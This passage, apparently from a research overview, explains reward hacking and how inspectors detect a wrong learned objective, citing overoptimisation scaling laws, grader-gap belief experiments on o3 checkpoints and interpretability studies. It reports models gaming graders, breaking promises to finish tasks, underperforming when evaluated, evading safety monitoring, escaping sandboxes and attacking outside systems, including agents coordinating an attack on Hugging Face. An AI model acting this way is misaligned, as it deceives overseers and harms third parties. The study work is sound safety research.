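The general theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend only on the current state and action. Suppose the available policies include an open set, meaning that for at least one policy, every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities gives another available policy. Then two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract mentions only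 the second case.) A useful simplification of the goal, which ignores some of its distinctions and keeps the rest, is therefore impossible.

A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. If the proxy's rewards and the goal's rewards rank policies differently, some small shift in these frequencies raises the proxy's sum and lowers the goal's. The system can make that shift if every small shift is available to it. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not prevent this, because that set also contains an open set, within which every small shift is available.

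The result changes for a finite list of policies. As long as at least two of them differ in how often they visit states and take actions, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that is neither indifferent nor equivalent to it. The cleaning robot without randomness is one example, since it has only eight possible policies. Designers can therefore guarantee unhackability by limiting what the system can do, but they would still have to find the right proxy.

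Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts any disagreement between proxy and goal, including behaviour that would serve the goal very well but score badly on the proxy. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so its failure to do so is no great worry. A hackable proxy may also cause no harm in practice, since training may never reach the policies on which it and the goal disagree. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising handwritten proxy rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem thus rules out a general guarantee but gives no probability of failure. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

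Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a later definition that is closer to what a developer would notice. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the two-goods example, going from (2, 2) to (10, 0) would not count, because the goal ends higher than it began. Going from (8, 2) to (10, 0) would count. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues and proves, under its own assumptions, that its repaired rewards are not hackable in this sense. Designers can satisfy this definition, but it allows a system to lose much of the true reward it gained, provided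 that it stays above the baseline.

### Measuring the turning point

Neither theorem gives the location of the peak. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 for language models of the GPT-3 generation. Developers often train such models with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then grades the language model's answers. The reward model is a proxy for what people prefer. Checking it against people at every stage of optimisation would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of them.

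The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a question, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means more pressure. To measure the pressure, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For best-of-n, the divergence between the chosen answers and the original model's answers is log n − (n − 1)/n. They defined d as its square root and found that the gold reward follows

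R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The term αd is the gain from selecting better answers, and βd² is the loss, which starts small and grows faster. Setting the slope, α − 2βd, to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). At twice that distance the whole gain is gone.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 147 answers per question. The reward falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000. The decline is slow because d grows very slowly with n. The proxy score keeps rising as the gold reward falls, so the person running the system sees nothing wrong.

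Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tested it with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, a different curve fitted: R(d) = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold reward and reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at nearly the same KL distance. In their set-up, penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold reward at a given distance.

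They attribute the shortfall in α mainly to regressional noise and most of β to extremal failures, where answers drift away from those the proxy was trained to judge. On this reading, a larger grader has a smaller β because it scores unfamiliar answers more accurately.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation also occurs when a language model is trained directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model as the proxy. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with GPT-4's judgements of answers in place of the gold reward. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall that both curves describe.

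The other extension concerns data. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling on the true gain from any method that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The derivation assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. When K is small, the model has not moved far enough to make full use of the comparisons. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the data cannot support any further gain in quality, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

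Because of the logarithm, extra data helps only a little. If p is 1, raising M from 30,000 to 300,000 takes ten times the labelling but raises the data's ceiling by only about 10%, from 4.7σ to 5.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew in line with √log M. This fit explained 97% to 99% of the variance when the labels were exact and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than √log M, so the exact form is uncertain in that case. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M.

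Every one of these experiments that uses a reward model measures the gap between a small grader and a larger one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not measure a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want. For example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The people who judged it preferred what they saw, so a perfect model of their choices would have made the same mistake, and more comparisons would not have helped.

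Gao and colleagues also left out adversarial failures because they judged that the models of 2022 were not capable enough to manipulate a grader. They warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could do this.

### Experiments that reward cheating

Researchers have deliberately let current models learn to manipulate graders, mainly to see whether the habit spreads beyond the tasks where the models learned it. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an early test by Anthropic from November 2025. The researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat and also began to deceive people about its aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weaker tool for detecting misbehaviour. Telling the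 model during training that such hacks were allowed greatly reduced these side effects, while strict warnings against hacking increased them. The model exploited the scoring in both cases, so the harm depended partly on how training presented the cheating.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a larger experiment. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model the size of its Opus line on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew were hackable. An environment is a set of tasks and the program that scores them. Anthropic thinks a real training run might plausibly produce a similar result if the company had not worked to prevent and detect hacking.

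The cheating spread beyond the training tasks. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked a third party's systems even though the instructions put all targets outside the test off limits and it had described the systems as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, to give dangerous advice about biological weapons when a grader would score it well, and to evade safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

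The model seemed well behaved where there was no clear grader or where misbehaving could not earn a higher score. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand. They call it a reward-seeker, meaning that it does what it believes the grader rewards. This fault is narrower than general malice, but it can lead to serious harm wherever harm raises the score. It is also hard to catch with ordinary behavioural tests, because in many of them the model has nothing to gain from misbehaving.

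In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of hackable coding tasks. Both learned to hack reliably, and they also hacked new tasks with a different structure. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yet neither model developed the egregious misalignment that earlier work had led people to expect.

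Both research groups found that reward hacking spreads to new tasks, so that result is fairly secure. How often it leads to worse behaviour is still unknown. The two experiments used different models, tasks and tests, and any of these could explain the different outcomes. Anthropic's experiment also relied on simulated attacks and a training run with known flaws deliberately left in place. Its researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent cybersecurity incidents.

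### What evaluations have found

Evaluations test models as their developers built them, without extra training to cheat, and can measure how often a model takes a shortcut when one is available. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives 13 leading models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to cheat. A model can skip a check it should have run, infer the answer from information near the task, or tamper with the functions that evaluate its work. Some tasks form chains, with longer chains standing in for longer independent work.

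Gray Swan, an AI security company, published a wider comparison in December 2026, as part of a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* report the same rates of reward hacking over 25 test scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
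| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

According to iAfrica, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests.

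A spread this wide suggests that how developers train a model makes a large difference, and that current methods do not inevitably produce frequent hacking. The exact rates deserve less weight because 25 scenarios are a small sample of the situations an AI agent meets. Repeating them many times makes the rates more precise but does not make the sample more varied. The scenarios were also designed to include opportunities to cheat, so a rate of 62.8% does not mean that the model cheats on most ordinary work.

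In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) argues that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways and that models increasingly cheat on tests. The overview comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Gray Swan's figures are consistent with the first claim, because a model can hack rarely and still do it skilfully. They also show that a newer model does not necessarily hack more often.

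A benchmark score is a proxy for competence, so Goodhart's law applies to evaluations too. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, points out that when a model solves an evaluation task through a loophole, the evaluation may not measure what its designers intended. The score is then a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Loopholes also put models that follow the intent of the instructions at a disadvantage, because those models do the harder task.

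In July 2026, agents being evaluated at OpenAI used a shared message board that nobody had authorised to coordinate an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices to reconstruct what had happened, and METR reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises the findings and says the agents' apparent motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That motive fits the pattern of reward-seeking, but it is inferred from what the agents did and wrote, and noze adds that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

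### Evidence from deployment

Much less is known about how often this happens in ordinary use. The hospital algorithm and Twitter's feed were deployed systems whose proxies diverged from the goal, but researchers did not vary the optimisation pressure in either case to find where performance on the goal peaked. Gray Swan's rates come from constructed scenarios, and the July attack, though it hit a real company, began in an evaluation. None of this evidence gives a rate of reward hacking in everyday tasks. Developers could estimate one by monitoring their own systems, if the monitors can detect a hack.

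Deployed systems also lack the gold reward that let Gao and colleagues see the peak. If a company trains a coding assistant to pass unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves correctly), the pass rate rises whether the assistant is writing better code or only getting better at passing the tests. Someone has to examine the code by another standard to tell which is happening.

After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed any sign of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target such behaviour directly, including a security exercise that a model can solve only by breaking the rules. Anthropic also expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

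## Why good test scores do not reveal the learned objective

Even unit tests that pass all correct code and fail all incorrect code cannot show whether a coding assistant has learned to write correct code or to write whatever passes the tests. Both objectives produce the same score, and more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit several explanations equally well.

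Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses, makes the point exact. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that a model pursues the intended goal and H₂ the hypothesis that it pursues the grader's approval. After someone observes behaviour b:

P(H₁ | b) / P(H₂ | b) = [P(b | H₁) / P(b | H₂)] · [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

When the grader rewards exactly the intended behaviour, a competent model acts the same way under both hypotheses. The first ratio on the right is then 1, so the odds do not change. A developer who began at fifty-fifty would still be there after a million perfect results. But if a model would take some action 90% of the time under H₂ and 10% of the time under H₁, seeing that action once multiplies the odds in favour of H₂ by nine.

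### Equal scores, different behaviour

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a simple video game. The coin always lay at the right end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case of right outputs for the wrong reasons. Both rules lead to the coin in every training level, so the agent would have scored excellently on a thousand new levels of the same design, and only a level with the coin somewhere else could show which one it had learned.

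In this game, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, whereas the score in the boat race was a bad proxy for what its designers wanted. So a model can learn the wrong objective even when its designers have stated the right one, if the training cases do not distinguish between the two.

Højmark and colleagues' other example is a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken the picture. A simplified version shows why a test set may miss this. Let s be 1 if the lungs show signs of disease and 0 if they don't, let h be 1 if the image carries one hospital's marker, and let the model compute

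prediction = w₁s + w₂h

If every sick patient in the data came from the hospital with the marker and every healthy patient came from elsewhere, s and h are always equal. Any weights that add up to 1 then give perfect predictions on both the training patients and those held back for testing. At a new hospital that doesn't use the marker, a sick patient scores 1 from a model with weights (1, 0), 0.5 from one with (0.5, 0.5), and 0 from one with (0, 1). All three models had the same perfect test score, so no one can use it to choose among them.

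In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes details such as the starting weights. The models had nearly equal test scores but behaved differently on stress tests, such as eye photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Because only the seed differed, chance determined which rule each model learned, and the usual test scores did not reveal the difference.

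### Why adding training cases may not be enough

An obvious remedy in the coin example is to put the coin in different places during training. An agent that only runs right would then miss coins and lose reward. This works because the designers can build levels in which the wrong rule scores worse than the right one.

It may not work on a reward-seeker. Let r(x, y) be the grader's score for output y on task x, and let y* be the output that the designers intend. A model that correctly predicts the grader and picks the highest-scoring output gets

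max_y r(x, y) ≥ r(x, y*)

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the grader is right. When the grader is wrong, the reward-seeker may score higher than a model that behaves as intended. Each new training task also comes with a grader, so adding tasks never puts a well-informed reward-seeker at a disadvantage. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on their experiment, Højmark and colleagues give this as a reason why reward-seeking may be hard to remove. The inequality assumes that the model predicts its grader correctly, but real models sometimes misjudge what a grader rewards or whether there is one.

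Reading the model's written reasoning helps somewhat. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. A training version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4. On tests built to provoke such behaviour, two versions of the model wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Evidently, a model can act on information about its grader without writing it down. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

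An experimenter could instead state the grader's preference in the prompt and watch what the model does, but a capable model may recognise the test. One OpenAI model sided with users, as a well-aligned model would, but it reasoned that it should do so because the graders would reward it, which was the motive the test was meant to detect.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Before testing models, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, changed what the models had learned about their graders. They measured reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changed when its beliefs about the grader changed. A "belief" here is information that the model can repeat when asked and that affects its behaviour.

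The researchers finetuned a model (gave a finished model extra training) on synthetic documents. A language model wrote thousands of articles, memos, textbook passages and transcripts that presented an invented fact as true, for example that OpenAI's automatic code graders prefer one style of programming. The researchers then trained the model under study on this text in the same way it had first learned from ordinary text. The documents described only what people or graders preferred. If they had described AI models adopting the preferred style, the model under study might simply have imitated them.

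The researchers chose three stylistic details of Python code that have no right answer. The code can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a longer loop, put text in single or double quotation marks, and either catch errors and carry on or stop at the first one.

In early trials, the documents gave only one party's preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that a fictional European law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour changed by about as much whichever party the documents described, so the trials failed to show whom it was trying to please. An ordinary helpful model could likewise write in the grader's preferred style because it infers that users want that style too.

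The researchers solved this by setting two parties against each other and training two copies of the model. In the first copy's documents, the grader G prefers feature f and another party D prefers its opposite, ¬f. The second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

where each rate is the share of answers that contain feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means that it sides with the other party.

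As an invented example, suppose f is comprehensions and a model uses them in 60% of its answers before finetuning. Reading so much about comprehensions raises this rate by 5 points in both copies. Siding with the grader raises it another 15 points in the first copy and lowers it 15 in the second. The rates are then 80% and 50%, a gap of 30 points. An experimenter with only the first copy would see a rise of 20 points and could not tell how much of it came from exposure. Subtracting one rate from the other removes the original habit and the effect of exposure, because both copies share them.

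The subtraction does not correct for differences in how convincing the documents are. If the documents about the grader were more convincing than those about users, the grader's preference would influence both copies more than the users' preference, and the gap would be positive even for a model with no special tendency to favor graders. The researchers tried to prevent this by matching the two sets in length, number, variety and tone. Each set had 4,600 documents, or about 10 million tokens (pieces of words).

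The paper mostly reports the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a rate p. This scale gives more weight to small changes near 0% or 100%. If a model already uses a style 97% of the time, that rate can rise by only three percentage points, however strongly the model responds to the documents.

### What happened as o3's training went on

The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save during training. They came from a part of o3's reinforcement learning that targeted only capabilities and included no safety training. The documents described the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. The law served as a control because it has little relevance to a coding model. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairings of these four parties, three style choices and two directions.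 They tested every copy on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over those tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the first and last checkpoints in all three pairings, and the estimated probability of growth rounded to 1.000 in each. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to anything they read. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems, but in coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank (the probability of growth was 0.17).

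Using quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to complete a programming job that required a restricted editing tool, but to get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, as a share of about 300 runs per condition.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
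|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap between these rates is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. A model that followed its developer's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern, breaking its promise more often in the right-hand column. The late checkpoint kept its promise in 91% of runs in that column, even though the documents described leaders who wanted the task done at any cost. An evaluator who saw only those runs would have called the model honest.

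The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any documents, so the first set did not teach it to lie. The early checkpoint became much more honest under both sets, and the researchers suspect that the constant discussion of honesty made promises more prominent. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The test also resembled situations in the documents, which may have made the new beliefs easier to apply, but the same pattern appeared in a second test where the model had to falsify regulatory reports or face bad consequences.

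### Does the gap measure reward-seeking?

Nobody knows the true objective of an o3 checkpoint, so Højmark and colleagues also tested models whose objectives they had some idea of. They trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps pointed to the right party every time. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the measure, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its role least well. Their explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results.

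A second check used two models that Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, had separately trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the unit tests. On short Python problems, the mean grader gap for comprehensions was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had adopted the cheating more strongly. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest that training to cheat had also made them more sensitive to graders in general.

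Højmark and colleagues raise most of the serious objections to the o3 result themselves. One is that later checkpoints recall the documents more often while they work, which could explain the growing gap. They therefore counted only the answers in which the model's reasoning recalled the documents correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each grader pairing. But on many tasks this filter discarded nearly all the early checkpoint's answers, so the comparison rests on few cases.

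Another objection is that the documents are not equally plausible. A code grader might well check quotation marks, but it is odd to claim that OpenAI's executives care about them. A constant difference in plausibility would cancel out when the researchers compare checkpoints, but not if a model learned during training how real graders behave and so found the grader documents more believable. When the researchers asked the checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were, the later one gave slightly lower ratings for all four parties, with no clear advantage for the grader. They call this weak evidence, because a model's stated rating may not reflect how far the text changed its behaviour. They also propose, but have not yet run, a test that sets the grader against Python's official style guide. The guide is at least as closely tied to coding as a grader is, so subject matter alone would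 not easily explain why a model still followed the grader.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, written before the experiment, argues that focusing on AIs that care about reward in particular leaves out nearby motivations that are at least as plausible. The grader gap cannot distinguish all of these. A model might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification and pursue something else later, and both would produce a positive gap. Højmark and colleagues accept this and define reward-seeking broadly enough to cover both. Another Redwood Research essay notes that describing an AI by its motivations only models its inputs and outputs, and makes no claim about the mechanisms inside it. On that view, the 78-point gap describes how the late checkpoint responds to information about graders but doesn't explain what produces the response.

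The result also covers only one training run, mostly short tasks, and parties whose preferences the researchers invented. They needed many attempts to find a method that worked, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean that it is not a reward-seeker or that it did not believe the documents. More capable models might also recognise that someone has planted a belief.

The largest weakness in the evidence is that the o3 checkpoints had no safety training. In March 2026, OpenAI had examined the same run with one of the tests of falsified reports. The late checkpoint misbehaved in 95.2% of samples, and the released o3 misbehaved in 0.7%. Written reasoning about oversight and rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Safety training may have given the model better reasons for behaving well, or the model may have stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. OpenAI wrote that it could not yet distinguish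 the two, so the drop in misbehavior does not show which objective the model learned. A natural next step would be to repeat the belief experiment on the released model, but finetuning can weaken earlier safety training, so a large gap might partly reflect damage from the experiment itself.

### Evidence that can separate objectives

Evidence about which objective a model learned has to come from cases where the possible objectives would lead to different behaviour. Designers can sometimes find or build such cases, for example by placing a coin in the middle of a game level or testing on X-rays from a new hospital. But they must first think of the alternative objective. A team that tested its game agent only for chasing bright colours could wrongly approve an agent that had just learned to run to the right.

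When the rival objective is the grader's approval, a new test may not be enough, because the model can seek approval on that test too. The experimenter then has to change something that would affect the model's behaviour under one hypothesis but not the other. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs. OpenAI changed the incentives in a question-answering test. In one version, it told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other, that scoring below it would. Over o3's training, reasoning about being evaluated increased only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

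The same approach could address the question that the grader gap leaves open, which is whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or only to protect some later aim. If it seeks approval only to protect a later aim, it should stop once it believes that the grader can no longer affect its future. Otherwise, it should carry on as before.

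## How inspection finds a wrong objective

Højmark and colleagues already suspected reward-seeking when they designed their belief experiment, and they built it to detect only that. An inspector with no such suspicion must first form one. She can read the model if it is simple enough. Otherwise, she can use post hoc explanations or audit the model by investigating its behaviour, training data and internal activity. Researchers have tested all of these methods, and the results depend heavily on how much the inspector knows beforehand about what she is looking for.

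### Reading the model itself

The best-known flaw found by reading a model comes from pneumonia care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how American researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. When patients who died were randomly paired with survivors, a neural network gave the higher risk to the patient who died 86% of the time (an AUC of 0.86), compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler standard method. A third model, made of if-then rules, was less accurate than the network, but people could read it. One of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

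The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death matched the records, even though doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent home the patients who most needed intensive care. A child protection agency's records have the same defect when its help makes some children look low-risk.

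The neural network had learned from the same records, so it had probably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind the network contained, so they used logistic regression instead.

Caruana and colleagues later showed that a readable model could be about as accurate as an unreadable one on this problem. They used an additive model, which calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds the contributions together:

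log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age, and a few terms fⱼₖ cover pairs of inputs that matter in combination. The curves can take almost any shape, but a doctor can read each one as a graph. On data from 14,199 patients, the model's AUC was about 0.86, slightly better than that of a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees and is very hard to interpret.

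The graph for asthma showed a lower risk, as the old rule had. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk, possibly because these patients got faster or closer care too. A doctor could find these patterns by going through the graphs in order, without suspecting them first.

Doctors could also edit the model's terms. In an invented example, a patient's other inputs give a 10% risk of death and the asthma term is −0.4 in log-odds, so the model predicts 6.9%. Setting the term to zero returns the prediction to 10%, and setting it to +0.4 raises the prediction to 14.2%. Deleting asthma from the data before training would be less safe, because related inputs such as wheezing could absorb its effect and hide it.

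The right value for the edited term can't be estimated from the records, because they contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care. The edit may also lower the model's test score, because the edited model predicts a high risk for test patients with asthma, who also received intensive care and mostly survived. A team that chose models by test score alone would undo the correction.

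### Whether readers notice the flaw

Caruana and colleagues were looking for errors, but people who use a model to do a job are focused on that job, and making a flaw visible may not help them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw how the model calculated them, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom.

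Most of the apartments were ordinary, but one had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its estimate was much too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the calculation corrected this error less than those who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, except among participants who saw a message pointing out the apartment's unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overwhelmed people and distracted them from the apartment.

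The researchers had used the calculation to see that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments to exploit this flaw. They add that the same analysis would have been harder with a black box, a model whose workings people cannot see or follow. The readable model therefore helped the researchers find its weak points, even though it hindered the participants who were trying to price apartments. The participants were members of the public working with one small model, and trained inspectors might do better.

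A model's size also affects how well people can understand it. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what supposedly readable models would predict, and how the prediction would change if an input changed. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic steps grew. In the Poursabzi-Sangdeh experiments, people likewise found a model with eight inputs much harder to predict than one with two. A doctor may therefore understand each graph in the pneumonia model and still struggle to work out what it will predict for a particular patient.

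### Explaining a model nobody can read

Post hoc explanations are meant to give an inspector similar insight into a black box. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether they expose spurious signals, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it. The researchers added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the same signal to other images made the model reassign more than 85% of them to that class. For sound models, that rate was below 10% for every signal.

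They then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds. SmoothGrad highlights the pixels that most affect a prediction. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Influence functions find the training images that contributed most to a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

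| Explanation | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rated the flawed model below the midpoint of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations work when the user doesn't know about the signal. But even without a warning, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. Two of the three left the median rating of the sound model at 4. The explanations seem to have made people more hesitant, although not enough to reject the model.

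False alarms were a more serious problem. The researchers compared each highlighted image with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. For dog breeds, four highlighting methods averaged 0.71 to 0.88 when the model relied on the tag, and 0.73 to 0.81 when it ignored the tag. An inspector who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the model used it. The methods were also poor at revealing a model's reliance on background blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

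*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown spurious signals, and argues that some may be effective. This doesn't contradict the results with human participants, because explanations can differ measurably between flawed and sound models without a person being able to see the difference.

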